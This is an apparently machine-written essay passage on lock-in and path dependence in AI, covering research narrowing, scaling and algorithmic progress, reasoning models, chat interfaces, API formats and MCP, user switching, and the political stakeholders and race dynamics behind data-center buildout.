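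The 2020 paper also gave mistaken advice on how to divide compute between a bigger model and more text, favoring models that were too big for their data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that researchers corrected this only in 2022. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the correction makes almost no difference to a run of 10^20 operations but is worth a factor of ten or more in compute at the largest scales. So even the people most committed to scaling had explored it incompletely. But because they all measured loss, they could settle the question once somebody ran the right experiment.

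More data doesn't always help either. Lonneke van der Plas, a researcher MacKenzie interviewed, works on Maltese, which has about half a million native speakers. Much of the Maltese text online is bad machine translation, and a model trained on all of it is much worse than one trained on carefully selected text.

### Measuring the narrowing

The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* describes a 2020 study by Klinger and colleagues that tried to measure how varied AI research was. They identified about 100,000 AI articles among 1.8 million in a large preprint archive, used the abstracts to sort them by topic, and calculated several indicators of diversity.

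One standard measure of diversity, Rao–Stirling, shows what such indicators can detect. It takes every pair of topics, multiplies their shares of the papers by the distance between them, and adds up the results:

D = Σ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

If three topics have nothing in common (a distance of 1) and each has a third of the papers, D is 0.67, counting each pair in both orders. If one topic grows to 80% of the papers and the others shrink to 10% each, D falls to 0.34. If the shares are equal but the topics are closely related, with a distance of 0.2 between each pair, D is only 0.13. Publishing ten times as many papers in the same proportions does not change D.

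Klinger and colleagues found that the diversity of topics in AI research grew from the late 2000s, then leveled off and began to fall in the mid-2010s, as research concentrated on deep learning (neural networks with many layers). Publishing boomed during this period, and 60% of the AI papers they studied appeared after 2018. In 2020, a fifth of AI papers had at least one author from a company. Companies covered a narrower range of topics than universities, even after adjusting for how much each published, and other researchers cited company papers more. Several elite universities, including MIT and Stanford, were also less diverse than their size would suggest.

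This is good evidence that published research was narrowing by 2020, but it doesn't show that companies caused the narrowing. AlexNet's success was a sensible reason to drop some other topics, and the OECD essay concedes that concentrating on deep learning may have saved researchers from dead ends.

The figures also predate ChatGPT, and papers are now a worse guide to what leading companies are trying. A count of published topics would miss dozens of unusual ideas that a company could be testing in private. When the evaluation group METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains what METR could and couldn't publish.

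Published model designs have become more varied in one respect, since most of the 2026 releases in the survey described earlier were hybrids. But these hybrids are different ways of arranging attention and similar operations, so the increase in variety would be modest under a measure that accounts for how much designs differ from one another.

### Why sensible researchers explore too little

Suppose a year's work on the dominant method reliably produces an improvement worth 10, and the researcher gets full credit for it. A new approach would be worth 1,000 to society if it worked, but the researcher would receive only 100 because others would copy it. If it failed, the researcher would get nothing.

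If the new approach has a probability p of success, the researcher expects 100p from it and should try it only if p is above 10%. Society expects 1,000p, so it would gain from the attempt whenever p is above 1%. Researchers who correctly judge their own interests will therefore leave ideas with a chance of success between 1% and 10% untried.

The OECD essay adds that innovators may avoid a second-tier technology because they would have to compete with the dominant one, and may choose quick returns even when they know a slower approach would be better. Competition to be first to publish or launch a product makes this worse.

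A large company could keep more of the gains. If it kept 500 of the 1,000, it would try anything with more than a 2% chance of success. By this reasoning, companies should explore more widely than university researchers, but Klinger and colleagues found the opposite when they compared the two groups' papers. One likely reason is that deep learning makes a company's existing data and computers more valuable, so the company has more to gain from improving the dominant method.

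Small tests of new ideas save compute, but they can mislead researchers. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements help little or even do harm in small training runs and become useful only in large ones. For example, experiments that Forethought describes compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older recurrent design. At 10^15 operations, using the transformer instead of the LSTM was equivalent to having about six times as much compute, and at 10^17 it was equivalent to having 28 times as much. The researchers extrapolated a figure of about 91 times at the scale of the original 2017 transformer.

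A university group with a small budget would still have noticed a sixfold gain, but it might miss an idea that starts out slightly worse than the standard method and pulls ahead only in runs that cost millions of dollars. An idea can also look promising only at small scale, as MiniMax's hybrid did. Only a few rich companies can find out for certain how an idea performs at large scale, and they already have the most invested in the current approach.

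### Benchmarks and skills

A benchmark, a shared test for comparing models, has increasing returns because the more people report their scores on it, the more useful the next score is. But a new approach usually starts out behind, and a ranking doesn't measure how fast it might improve. The OECD essay warns that teams racing to beat benchmark records are more likely to work on deep learning than to explore alternatives.

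The preference for tasks that a computer can grade gives AI researchers a reason to work on math and programming before subjects where experts disagree about the right answer. This preference has lasted longer than individual benchmarks, which don't stay useful long enough to determine the direction of research. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks (2025)* notes that models reach the top of the scale on most benchmarks within years or even months.

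Skills are a slower source of momentum. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) describes graduate school as an apprenticeship in existing methods. Someone who has spent years learning one method will find it hard to switch, even if a better one exists. Colleagues with the same training review their papers and grant applications, and grant agencies want preliminary results, which are easier to produce with an established method. AI engineers who know how to keep thousands of chips working on one training run are in a similar position to the chemists at BASF, who had mastered high-pressure chemistry and looked for more uses for it.

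Researchers' skills probably do more to stop them from looking for an alternative than to stop them from adopting one that clearly works. Most image recognition specialists in 2012 had built their careers on methods other than neural networks, but they quickly retrained after AlexNet achieved a large, public improvement on a benchmark they already trusted.

### The turn to reasoning

In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which takes extra compute for each answer. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

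Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of capability. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested for a change of pace by fitting eight kinds of curve to earlier results and checking how well each predicted later ones. On three of four measures, progress had clearly sped up, and reasoning models were improving two to three times as fast as others. These measures mostly cover math and programming, where answers are easy to check. The fourth measure used unusual programming tasks, with only five attempts and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

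Pretraining loss misses most of this progress, as Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains. Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling paper, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of the figures behind the point, using Anthropic's own version of the capability index:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
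| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores lower than both reasoning models. A developer who judged models only by the original scaling curve would have preferred GPT-4.5.

Researchers in this paradigm can evidently change direction, as they did with reasoning models. They changed quickly because they could keep the transformer and the chips, and reinforcement learning gave them another way to use compute to improve results. In Dosi's terms, reasoning models look like a new trajectory in an old paradigm. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, supports this reading. Pachocki writes that the various methods of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that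 comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

Developers also kept working on pretraining. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) takes the same data as proof that pretraining can still improve. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so progress on other kinds of text may have been slower.

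### Better algorithms or bigger runs

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Moggi had named Anthropic as a company whose new models depend on systematically larger runs. The 2026 runs may still have been larger than earlier ones, but larger runs now seem to explain less of the growth in capabilities.

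Algorithmic progress means reaching the same capability with less training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the term a bit of a misnomer, because the gains come from better data as well as better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates the improvement at about sixfold a year. If the compute used in a leading training run also grows 4.5-fold a year, the combined effect is like multiplying compute by 27 each year. On a logarithmic scale, as used in scaling laws, efficiency gains account for 54% of that growth (ln 6 ÷ ln 27). If companies stopped making their training runs bigger, efficiency gains would account for all of the growth.

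This weakens the claim that researchers only know how to scale, but it does less to undermine Moggi's conclusion about concentration. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If many improvements are visible only in large runs, a company with more chips can test more ideas properly. Its lead would then come more from thousands of experiments than from one enormous training run. Rivals could still copy the results, as Chinese developers do when they build on each other's published designs, so the lead would last only while the company kept its results secret.

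### When AI does the research

AI now does some of this research. Mabrok worries that it could become the most powerful source of lock-in so far, because it makes existing methods more productive and gives scientists less reason to leave them. In the example above, suppose AI doubles the value of a year's work on the dominant method from 10 to 20 but doesn't help with new approaches. A researcher would then try a new approach only if its chance of success were above 20%, rather than 10%.

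AI may also make new approaches faster to test. If a researcher can try two in a year, the threshold returns to 10%, and if they can try five, it falls to 4%. AI therefore widens the search only if it speeds up work on new approaches more than work on the established one.

Mabrok gives several reasons to hope for this. AI models learn from text that includes abandoned theories as well as successful ones, so a model could match a forgotten method to a current problem. A model also has no career to protect. These arguments are plausible, but a model also learns from that text which theories experts have rejected, and the company that trains it may have invested heavily in one approach. Mabrok's claim that most AI for science reinforces existing paradigms is also an impression, not based on a count.

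There is some experimental evidence that AI can find things people overlooked. Mabrok mentions moves in the board game Go that experts found alien, and a 2021 project in which machine learning picked out mathematical patterns that led to new conjectures. Both cases had a reliable way to check the result. The kernels that Kimi K3 wrote are more directly relevant, because a new model design needs new kernels before anyone can test it fairly.

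Most measurements of AI's effect on AI research concern speed. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase to AI doing research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests that Anthropic may instead have started large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If this explanation is right, part of the apparent effect of AI on research is one company catching up with another's method, which is a sign that companies are converging on the same ideas.

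Neither explanation settles whether AI leads researchers to try a wider range of ideas. A company could test this by giving AI agents to only some of its research teams, giving every team the same compute, and counting how many unfamiliar designs each team takes as far as a large training run.

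## Chat interfaces and the standards around them

Researchers' choices about training also affected how the public uses AI. Most people use a language model by typing a message and reading the reply, but the first commercial models didn't work this way. Since chat became the norm, two technical standards have spread: a format for sending messages to a model, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to other software.

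### From completing text to conversation

When OpenAI began selling access to its GPT-3 model in 2020, the model continued whatever text it received. Someone who typed a question might get an answer or several more questions, since both are common on web pages. To translate "cheese" into French, a user would write a few English words with their French translations, add "cheese" at the end, and let the model supply the translation.

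OpenAI then trained models to follow plain instructions. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the creation of ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that these models were easier to use but had a poorly defined job. He said the task of completing a text "in a nice or helpful way" confused the model and the people who wrote and rated its training examples. Those people already had an idea of how a helpful robot should talk, so training on dialogue gave the model a more coherent personality.

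A chat model still continues a text. Its developer formats each training conversation as one document, with markers where each speaker's turn begins, and trains the model to write the assistant's turns. When a user sends a message, software adds it and a marker for the assistant's turn to the document, and the model continues from there. Developers therefore make a chat model partly through their choice of training data. Adding a message box to GPT-3 would not have been enough to produce ChatGPT, though Schulman thought that adding one to OpenAI's latest instruction-following model would have come fairly close.

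### What OpenAI planned and what it didn't

OpenAI chose chat deliberately. Schulman had worked on WebGPT, a system that answered questions by browsing the web. He had noticed that people wanted to ask follow-up questions and that the model sometimes needed to ask what they meant. His team made the next version conversational and worked on it for most of 2022.

ChatGPT's success was much less planned. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and the first versions that could follow instructions were so good that, in Schulman's words, "People forgot about chat for a little while". OpenAI released ChatGPT that November as a "research preview". In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven reports that Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, described it as an early look at a more polished version of a two-year-old technology. OpenAI also wanted the public's feedback on ChatGPT's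 flaws. According to a press account that Willison (2023) quotes, some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

Schulman was speaking in 2024, when hindsight could make chat look like the obvious choice, but other laboratories had also chosen it before ChatGPT launched. Google had built the chatbots Meena and LaMDA, its sister company DeepMind had described an assistant called Sparrow, and Anthropic was testing an early version of Claude. Chat would probably have become the usual interface without ChatGPT. The surprise launch had more effect on when this happened and which company got ahead.

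OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). A month later, Alphabet said its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, the trade publication PPC Land reported. These figures aren't directly comparable, because someone who opens an app once a month is counted in every monthly total but in only about a quarter of the weekly ones. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) points out that OpenAI may also count a person with several accounts or devices more than once. ChatGPT has over 100 million paying subscribers, including those on business plans, according to Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026).

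### Five reasons chat persists

Some of the things that keep people using chat also tie them to one company, while others don't.

| What lasts | Who would pay to change it | What it ties them to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Habits of writing and refining requests | Users | Chat with any assistant |
| Saved conversations and memory | Users | One assistant |
| Training data in the form of conversations | AI developers | Chat |
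| Products built around a message box | Companies that make the products | Chat, and sometimes one assistant |
| Code written for one message format | Software developers | Any supplier that accepts the format |

Habit does little to keep users with one company, because someone who has learned to use ChatGPT can use Gemini immediately. Memory does more, because an assistant with a record of a user's job, family and writing style gives better answers than one starting without it. OpenAI is also adding features that take effort to set up elsewhere, such as the wallet for purchases and password manager described in *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026).

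In Arthur's model, a neglected technology improves only if people adopt it, and training data works similarly. Developers train their models toward the persona of a chat assistant, as Schulman explained to Patel, and chat products supply more conversations to learn from. A company that wanted people and a model to work together by rearranging a diagram would have few examples to train on, and would first have to decide what good behavior looked like. AI-generated examples could reduce this disadvantage, but someone would still have to judge them.

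Other companies have also begun to build products inside chat. In 2025, OpenAI began letting people use outside apps within a ChatGPT conversation, and reported that 4 million developers had built with its tools (OpenAI, 2025). App makers gain access to ChatGPT's users, but they have to design around the conversation and depend on OpenAI to keep allowing their apps.

### A message format that rivals copied

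Software developers send requests to a model through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules for communicating with the supplier's computers. OpenAI introduced an API for chat in March 2023. Each request contains a list of messages, each labeled as the developer's, the user's or the assistant's, and the supplier returns the assistant's next message. OpenAI said that by July this format accounted for 97% of GPT use through its API. It retired many of its older text-completion models in January 2024.

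Many other suppliers, including DeepSeek and Google, accept the same format, as does the serving program vLLM. A developer can sometimes switch an application to a new supplier by changing only the web address, account key and model name. American law gives some protection to this kind of copying. In 2021, the Supreme Court ruled that Google's copying of about 11,500 lines of code from the Java language's programming interface was fair use.

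The original chat API also makes it easier to switch suppliers because the application sends the whole conversation with each request, so the supplier doesn't have to store it. The application can send five messages to one company's model and then send the sixth, with the first five attached, to a competitor's.

As more suppliers copy this format, it becomes harder to replace, but developers can change suppliers more easily. Suppose that 20 suppliers accept the format and somebody invents a better one. A supplier that accepted only the new format would lose customers whose code uses the old one, and a developer who wrote only for the new format would have just one supplier. Neither gains by switching alone, so the old format is locked in. But a developer who dislikes one supplier's prices can choose from 19 others.

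OpenAI's decisions fit this pattern. In March 2025 it introduced a newer interface, the Responses API, which can store conversations on OpenAI's servers, but it promised to keep supporting the chat format. Later that year it announced that it would close the Assistants API, which rivals had not widely copied. The Assistants API may have been less popular, so the comparison doesn't prove that OpenAI kept the chat format because rivals had copied it.

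Suppliers that accept the same API format can still differ in features and behavior. Anthropic offers a version of its API that accepts OpenAI's format, but mainly for testing, and recommends its own format for access to all of Claude's features. Models can also respond differently to the same instructions. Schieferdecker uses the term "software production lock-in" for organizations that have built their working methods, tests and knowledge bases around one AI model or platform. The argument is conceptual and doesn't estimate the cost of switching, but it identifies work that remains even when suppliers share a format. AI can rewrite the code that sends messages, but a bank would still need to check that a new model handles its customers' complaints as well as the old one did.

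### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*, MCP is needed because a model without tools can tell a user to open a calendar, find a document and send an email, but the user has to do each step.

Someone can make a calendar available to AI models by setting up a program called an MCP server. The server provides a list of tools, such as "find a free hour", that describes each tool and the information it needs. An AI application fetches this list and gives it to the model. When the model chooses a tool, it writes the tool's name and the details of the request. The application sends these to the server and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues.

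If ten AI applications each needed a separate connector for each of 1,000 tools, developers would have to write 10,000 connectors. With a shared protocol such as MCP, each application and each tool needs only one, or 1,010 in total. A new AI application would need 1,000 connectors without the protocol, but only one with it. MCP therefore works as a gateway that helps new assistants compete with established ones. It also has increasing returns, because each new tool makes MCP more useful to applications and each new application makes it more useful to toolmakers, so a rival protocol would have to attract both groups.

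Anthropic's competitors adopted MCP quickly. By December 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported it, and its software toolkits had over 97 million downloads a month, according to the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2025). *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) puts the figure at close to half a billion by July 2026. Downloads exaggerate the number of developers, since automated systems often download the same software repeatedly. But actual use has grown too, with ChatGPT users making 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August 2026 as in January (Agentic AI Foundation, *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless*, 2026), though one request can produce several calls.

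#### Who controls MCP

Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports shared software projects. Its governing board decides on budgets and new projects, while MCP's maintainers make the technical decisions. Eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, each paid $350,000 to become top-level members, according to The Stack. The fee buys influence over the foundation's strategy and spending, but no formal control of the protocol. Large companies also have informal power, because a protocol feature is of little use if ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot don't support it.

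#### How the maintainers changed it

*MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) explains that MCP's first version suited one AI application talking to a server program on the same computer. The two kept a connection open, and the server could keep a record of what had already happened. This worked badly for online services that run on many computers, because either later requests had to return to the same computer or all the computers had to share their records.

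The July 2026 version removed these sessions. Each request now carries the information needed to process it, so any available computer can respond. If a server needs to track something, such as a shopping basket, it can give the model a reference number to include in the next request. If a tool needs the user's approval, the server asks for it, and the application resends the original request with the answer.

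The change makes it easier to add capacity but leaves more work for the developers of individual services, as InfoQ's *Stateless MCP Removes Session Affinity Requirements for AWS Server Deployments* (2026) notes. For example, if the connection fails during a payment and the application resends the request, the service has to make sure the customer doesn't pay twice.

MCP's maintainers made this incompatible change while use was growing rapidly. Railways often found conversion too expensive once their networks were large, but MCP's maintainers could publish new toolkits and migration notes for everyone at once. Each request also includes its protocol version, so a service can support old and new versions during the changeover. MCP is still young, and later changes may be slower. A new rule requires at least twelve months between announcing that a feature is obsolete and removing it. This protects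 companies that rely on the feature, but the maintainers also have to keep a poor design for longer.

*The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists communication between agents and ways for agents to prove their identity among the next priorities. Outside groups can still influence these parts of the standard by joining the project's discussions before companies build products around them.

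### How often users and companies switch

Most assistants have a free version, so using a second one costs little. Yet the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reported in 2025 that fewer than 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users also visited another leading assistant. Most users apparently saw little reason to compare assistants.

ChatGPT's share of visits to AI chatbot sites nevertheless fell from about 87% to 65% in the year to January 2026, while Gemini's rose from about 6% to over 20%, according to the web analytics firm Similarweb. OpenAI reported soon afterwards that ChatGPT had six times as many web visits and mobile sessions as its nearest rival. Similarweb's figures imply a lead of only about three to one, but they don't cover mobile apps. CTV News reported that OpenAI reached a billion users later than it had planned, after facing more competition.

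ChatGPT's share can fall without its users leaving, because rivals could gain share by attracting new users or people who also use ChatGPT. ChatGPT grew from about 900 million weekly users in February 2026 to 1.2 billion in September.

The same thing seems to have happened among businesses. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated that OpenAI's share of the enterprise market fell from 50% in late 2023 to 25% in mid-2025, when Anthropic led with 32%. But only 11% of the companies it surveyed had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Both findings can be true because the market was growing fast. If a market doubles and all the growth goes to competitors, a company's share falls from 50% to 25% even if it keeps every customer. Menlo estimated that spending on model APIs more than doubled in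 six months.

So it has been easy for new customers to choose a different supplier, but this is little evidence of how easily established customers could leave, since those who stayed may have been either locked in or satisfied. Many large companies avoid lock-in by using several suppliers. In another Andreessen Horowitz survey from 2025, 37% of companies used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. Some said that switching was getting harder as they built agents, because they had spent a lot of time adjusting instructions and safeguards for a particular model.

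#### Moving a memory

Some assistants can import memories from a competitor. With the method Anthropic introduced for Claude in 2025, the user asks the old assistant to list its saved memories and pastes the answer into Claude. This works because memories are mostly ordinary sentences, which any language model can read. But the copy may be incomplete, and it doesn't include the user's connected accounts or permissions.

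European data protection law gives people the right to receive, in machine-readable form, the personal data they have provided to a company, and to pass it to another company. This should cover much of what a person types into a chatbot. But regulators' guidance excludes data the company has inferred, which could include what an assistant has inferred about a user's tastes. The right also doesn't require the new company to use the file well. An archive of old conversations only partly replaces a memory that an assistant uses automatically.

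I think an assistant's memory is a modest barrier to switching for someone who mainly asks questions, since a page of notes can replace much of it. It is a bigger barrier for someone who relies on the assistant to manage email, payments and appointments.

### Agents that still send messages

Agents could make chat less important because they can do long tasks without waiting for a message at every step. OpenAI's Dots, introduced in September 2026, are agents that keep working after the user closes ChatGPT. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to over 4,000 apps. Meta and the startup Instinct offer similar assistants.

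A Dot can also start a conversation. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, it notices that its user is working through dinner, suggests two meals for delivery and waits for approval before ordering. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a Dot that notices a price cut on a television its user recently bought and prepares a refund request.

People still communicate with Dots mainly through messages. They can use ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams, and since October they have also been able to text from their phones (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI now lets you text your Dot agent*). A separate screen, Activity View, lets them watch the agent's work and redirect it. Chat remains the front end, but it is becoming the place where people assign tasks, answer questions and approve purchases while more of the work happens elsewhere.

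Cost has slowed the move to agents. Dots use a lot of computing power, so until December OpenAI offered them to individuals only on a $100-a-month plan. It added them to its $20 plan after sending many tasks to cheaper models. One of these, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Users can keep writing to the same Dot while OpenAI changes the model behind it, so the interface can last longer than any one model.

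### The case against the message box

Many interface designers think chat is a poor way to use a computer. In *Why Chatbots Are Not the Future of Interfaces*, the designer Amelia Wattenberger argues that an empty text box gives people few clues about what they can do with it. A slider or a menu shows the choices, but chatbot users have to guess what to ask for and how to phrase it. The usability expert Jakob Nielsen adds that many people find it hard to describe what they want in writing, even in rich countries. For tasks such as cropping a photograph, it is easier to drag a corner than to describe where the edge should be.

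An interface other than chat has succeeded in programming. GitHub Copilot, released to testers in 2021, suggested code as programmers typed, much like the original text-completion models, and became popular before ChatGPT existed. Programmers now also assign whole tasks to agents by message, but many still use suggestions for small edits, where explaining the change would take longer than making it.

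Chat's main advantage is that designers don't have to predict what people will want. A menu works well for 20 functions, but nobody could make a usable menu of everything a general-purpose model can do. In chat, users can describe an unusual request and correct a misunderstanding in their next message. The message box doesn't need to change when a new model gains abilities. Chat also fits easily into phones, office software and voice assistants.

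The laboratories that chose dialogue before 2023 had no large base of chat users to protect, which suggests they chose it on its merits. That explanation is less convincing for every later product put behind a message box, because by then companies had the users, training data and code to make chat the easiest option. Designers can often fix this without abandoning chat by having the model respond to a written request with a map, a spreadsheet or a set of sliders that the user can work with directly.

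## Who has a stake in continuing, and who resists

As AI companies have spent more, shareholders, utilities, construction workers and the counties that tax data centers have come to depend on the spending, and many of them defend AI's growth politically. Opponents have organized too, mostly against data centers. By October 2026, American local governments in 445 counties had adopted 603 moratoriums (temporary bans) and other restrictions on data centers, according to Miklian's *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (2026).

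### Who depends on the buildout

The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American economic growth in the first half of 2025, though it made up only about 4% of the economy. This overstates AI's contribution, because the United States imports much of the equipment and the boom probably held back other industries by raising interest rates and electricity prices. But figures like this make politicians nervous about a slowdown. In November 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, cited an estimate that AI investment accounted for half of growth. He wrote, "We can't afford to go backwards," and warned that a reversal would risk a recession.

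Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan estimated in September 2025 that AI-related companies had produced 75% of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's launch. Anyone whose retirement savings are in an index fund therefore has a stake in AI, whether or not they use it. Employees of AI companies often have a much larger stake. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of their shares.

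Utilities gain from new data centers because the centers give them a reason to build power plants, and regulators let them earn a return on what they build. If the allowed return is 10% and shareholders supply half the money for a $1 billion plant, the plant can earn them $50 million a year.

Local governments gain tax revenue from data centers. Virginia's legislative auditors reported in 2024 that data centers supplied between less than 1% and 31% of local revenue in the five places where the industry was well established. A typical data center employed about 50 people full time, while building one could take 1,500 workers at its peak, so construction workers need companies to keep starting new ones. A county can keep taxing a finished data center, but it also needs some continued investment because much of the tax is on computer equipment that loses most of its taxable value within a few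 years.

A project can attract defenders before anyone builds it. In April 2026, Maine's legislature passed what would have been the first statewide moratorium. Governor Janet Mills supported a pause but vetoed the bill because it didn't exempt a $550 million project in Jay, a former mill town that she said "needs those jobs" (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

The industry also spends heavily on politics. Meta spent about $26 million lobbying the federal government in 2025, on AI and many other issues. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections), supports light regulation and a national law that overrides state AI laws. It started in August 2025 with over $100 million from donors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain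 ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

A group's spending shows that it wants influence, but not how much it has. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, even though several large technology companies had wanted to restrain the states.

### Governments that build the system

Hughes counted states among system builders, and several governments now fit the description. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centers and make federal land available for them. He also created a program to export complete packages of American AI, including chips, models and applications.

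The administration's *AI Action Plan* explains the reasoning: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". It warns that countries unable to buy American AI will turn to America's rivals. Arthur's account of competing technologies applies to this foreign policy, since each country that adopts American chips and software makes them more attractive to the next.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that the United States would let Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China so that Chinese developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack". Announcing a plan to lock in customers gives them a good reason to look elsewhere, and the Financial Times later reported that Chinese officials found such remarks insulting and discouraged companies from buying the chip.

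An August 2025 plan from China's government calls for AI devices and agents to reach 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Some local governments have cut electricity bills by up to half for data centers that use Chinese chips. China has also proposed a world AI cooperation organization based in Shanghai. Chinese officials present this as a way to share the technology more widely, but it could also help Chinese standards spread.

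Many smaller countries want their own computing power so they don't have to rely on foreign cloud companies. France announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in February 2025, and the European Union plans to support several very large AI computing centers. But most of these projects use American chips. South Korea's government and largest companies agreed in October 2025 to acquire more than 260,000 Nvidia GPUs. A country can control its data centers and still depend on Nvidia for the next generation of equipment.

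### Why restraint looks like losing

Suppose two rival governments each decide whether to race ahead with AI or hold back. The table gives one government's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

Each government scores one point more by racing than by holding back, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and score 1, although both would score 3 if they both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises alone don't help, because each government would gain by breaking its promise.

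But racing alone might be worth less than 4, for example because a government that rushes could suffer a serious accident at home. If racing alone is worth only 2, a government does best by doing what its rival does. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 3p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so holding back is better if p is more than one half.

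In this version, officials act on what they believe about the other country. If advisers in Washington convince the president that China will never slow down, the president should race, and Chinese officials who see this should race too. The prediction will then look correct even if both countries had been willing to hold back.

Nobody knows which version is closer to the truth. Much depends on how large and lasting the winner's advantage would be and how much of the danger would fall on the winner. Governments also choose repeatedly and can watch and respond to each other, so restraint may be possible even in the first version if each side can detect cheating quickly.

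### Does talk of inevitability make itself true?

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of large technology companies, makes a broader version of this argument in *Artificial Power* (2025). Companies claim that extremely powerful AI is coming soon and that China will get it first if America hesitates. Officials then treat the companies' plans as a matter of national security and offer the companies land, electricity, public contracts and lighter regulation. This support attracts investors, and eventually the industry becomes too important for the government to let it fail. By then the original claim seems much more plausible than it did at first.

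Similar claims appear in local disputes. Robert Montejo, a lawyer who represents data center developers, told S&P Global, "The real question isn't whether data centers will be built, they will be." He was arguing that companies should build them responsibly, but a county that believes they will be built anyway has less reason to refuse them.

Suppose a data center would pay a county $20 million a year in taxes and cause $12 million a year of harm there, such as noise and strain on the water supply. It would also raise the county's electricity bills by $15 million a year, even if it were built elsewhere in the region. If a neighboring county is sure to accept the project, residents will pay the higher bills anyway, so the county gains $8 million a year by accepting. If refusing would stop the project, accepting leaves the county $7 million a year worse off. The county's decision should therefore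 depend on whether it thinks the data center is inevitable.

A simpler explanation for AI's growth is that people find it useful, as the number of paying ChatGPT subscribers suggests. Promotion and investment can't always create a market. Mark Zuckerberg renamed Facebook's parent company Meta in 2021 because he expected virtual worlds to be the successor to the mobile internet. The division building them has since lost over $60 billion, and few people spend much time in them.

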